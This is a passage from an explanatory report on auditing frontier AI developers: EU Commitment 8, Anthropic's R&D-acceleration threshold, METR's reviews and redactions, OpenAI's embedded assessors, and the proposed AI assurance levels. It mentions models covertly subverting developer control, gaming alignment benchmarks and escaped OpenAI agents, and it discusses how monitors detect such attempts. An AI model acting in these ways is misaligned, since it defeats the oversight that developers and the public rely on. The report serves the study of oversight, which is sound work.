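The European Commission's study considers two principles of EU law that could support opposite conclusions here. One is that a provision should have a practical effect, which counts against appointing an engineer who has only Friday afternoons for the role. The other is proportionality, which a developer with 30 employees could cite to argue that a part-time appointment is enough. Assessing even this simple item therefore requires a judgment of degree.

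The other two measures are vaguer. Measure 8.2 requires "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing capacity for the people with these responsibilities. If a company with 3,000 employees assigns four of them to risk assurance, an auditor has no set number to compare that with. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. An auditor might ask whether staff can report concerns anonymously, but staff may be too afraid to use the reporting channel even if one exists.

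Despite these gaps, Commitment 8 is a better audit standard than a rule the company wrote for itself. Every signatory has the same commitment, anyone can read the study, and the study's recommendations draw on practice in other safety-critical industries. But the commitment covers how a company is organised, so a company with exemplary reporting lines could still set its virus limit at 40%.

### Anthropic's early warning threshold

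Assessors have already checked Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, against its own threshold. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is low, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviews parts of them.

AI might speed up AI research so much that developers lose control of the results. Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public version of the August 2026 report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

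With a limit of 2 and an estimate of 1.97, a measurement error of 2% is enough to change the verdict. Nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely, so when the estimate is this close to the limit, a number works no better than a word like "significant".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company can therefore exceed its own limit when the danger is small, and one with a lax limit could comply even if its models were very dangerous.

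METR has also assessed whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions, as well as whether the company followed its own rules. In a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

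This is more demanding than a check against the framework, because a company cannot pass just by following its own procedures. But METR had no published criterion for how much evidence is adequate. Another evaluator might have accepted the survey, and readers would have had to decide which evaluator to believe.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Until autumn 2026, Anthropic had more control over what such reviewers could publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older terms. They saw only the internal risk report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither.

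Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement on 15 October, under which a METR team now has "employee-like" access and will publish its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto a report (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require redactions.

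The criteria for these assessments are only partly public. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It wrote that embedded evaluators can verify that it keeps its safety commitments and can look for blind spots. Outsiders can read the published commitments, but blind spots can hardly be listed in advance, so the evaluators have to rely on their own judgement to find them. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

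METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report under the new terms, states METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December the company's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to provide the unredacted report because the information could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

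Anthropic has a valid reason to redact, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. It also has a commercial interest in keeping the method secret. An outsider cannot tell how much each reason contributed to a particular redaction.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The table draws on their announcements and on the passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

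| Assessor | What it examines | What it measures against | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four published claims | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | No published yardstick | It will publish some findings, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
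| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and later the monitoring of models | METR's own priorities within an agreed scope | OpenAI's general principles allow requests for redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | How well those tests, some of them not public, capture the behaviour | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

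#### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assignment comes closest to an audit. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether:

1. training gave models an incentive to subvert human control
2. strong tests can provoke them to do so
3. they have tried it during internal use
4. the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable

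These claims are public but hard to apply as criteria. Someone has to decide which tests count as "strong" (the second claim) and how often monitors must catch the reasoning (the fourth).

The third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, is clear. A single clear attempt would refute it, but confirming it is nearly impossible. If Apollo reads 3,000 randomly chosen records and finds no attempt, it can be about 95% confident that attempts occur in fewer than one record in 1,000. Among ten million records, there could still be nearly 10,000 attempts. Even that confidence is justified only if Apollo would recognise an attempt, which depends on the fourth claim.

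OpenAI had set out in September what it wants from assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, stated with its assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company manages a risk adequately. OpenAI asks assessors whether the evidence holds up and whether its teams followed the conditions of the safety case. It also invites them to challenge its assumptions, so an assessor can question the 40% limit itself as well as check whether the company kept to it.

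#### Access and independence

Critics consider the access too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Conversations with staff matter when assessors check a company against its own rules, because staff know which rules people ignore. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

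Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar limits. The six-week pilot is "not comparable" to employee-like access, and OpenAI approves the individual staff members. However, Transluce accepts no payment, will report which access requests OpenAI turned down, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can therefore see supporting evidence that the public has to take on trust.

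Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contract job for OpenAI. He is probably right by the accountants' definition, since OpenAI is both the company being examined and the main reader of the results.

Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose vulnerabilities, and Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* implements this requirement. The standard covers how audits are conducted and doesn't specify how safe a model must be. Frontier evaluators have therefore begun to agree on how to work, but there is not yet any agreement on what a developer must achieve.

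### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose corresponding author is Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves:

| Level | What the auditors can do | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly the properties of a particular system, with considerable reliance on what the company tells them | A starting point for all frontier developers |
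| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and cover more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL stands for AI Assurance Level, and AAL-1 corresponds to best practice when the scale was proposed in January 2026. An AAL-1 rating means that the auditors took a good deal on trust. The scale is finer than the accountants' division into limited and reasonable assurance, and it suits an industry in which access varies so much.

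The levels grade the auditor's evidence but don't set the standard the developer is audited against. An AAL-4 audit of the developer with the virus test could prove beyond serious doubt that the model scored 36% and that nobody tampered with the result, but the 40% limit might still be reckless. A higher level also doesn't guarantee that readers see more of the evidence. METR had unusually deep access at Anthropic, but the public still could not examine most of the best evidence.

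*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends evaluating companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as their own policies. It also recommends letting auditors define metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's choices, and proposes a public-interest body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

### Should the criteria be fixed yet?

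Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the escaped OpenAI agents, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method of measuring the danger. A developer's models may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught them to game the tests. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence first, so that scientists and rival companies can use it to develop shared standards.

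Fixed criteria would also become outdated quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model or the software around it, and proposes that findings lapse once their main assumptions no longer hold. A criterion could stop being useful in a similar way. If every new model answers 95% of the virus questions, a limit of 40% would block all of them, and legislators would have to decide whether the danger had grown or the test had stopped measuring it.

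However, without common criteria nobody can compare the results. In early 2027 a reader may have METR's opinion that Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold and Apollo's opinion on four claims about OpenAI, but neither will show which company is safer. A developer that sets itself a strict limit and exceeds it may look worse than one with a lax limit, which gives every company a reason to promise less.

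METR tried a partial solution in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, putting Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI through the same process during the same month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. A common process makes it more likely that differences between the findings reflect differences between the companies, but it does not set a pass mark.

Cotra's approach depends on evidence becoming public, and she concedes that redactions will limit this. Anthropic's redactions suggest that the limits can be severe. If the most informative evidence on the most important questions stays secret, outside scientists cannot derive standards from it, and that work will be left largely to the assessors and companies that have seen it.

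Some criteria could be fixed now, without waiting for the science, because they concern matters that change slowly. They could require each developer to publish its limits before testing, keep old versions of its framework available, explain any changes, and name the people responsible under Commitment 8. An assessor could check all of this against documents. The tests and numerical limits could still change as often as necessary, but a company that raised its limit from 40% to 50% would have to do so publicly.

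The European Commission is in the best position to compare the frameworks, since it supervises all of these providers under the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessment and safety practices after recent incidents. It also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers object that the most demanding duties still rely on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results. With that capacity, the Commission could ask a developer why its limit was 60% when its competitors had settled on 30%, provided it first got them all to use the same test.
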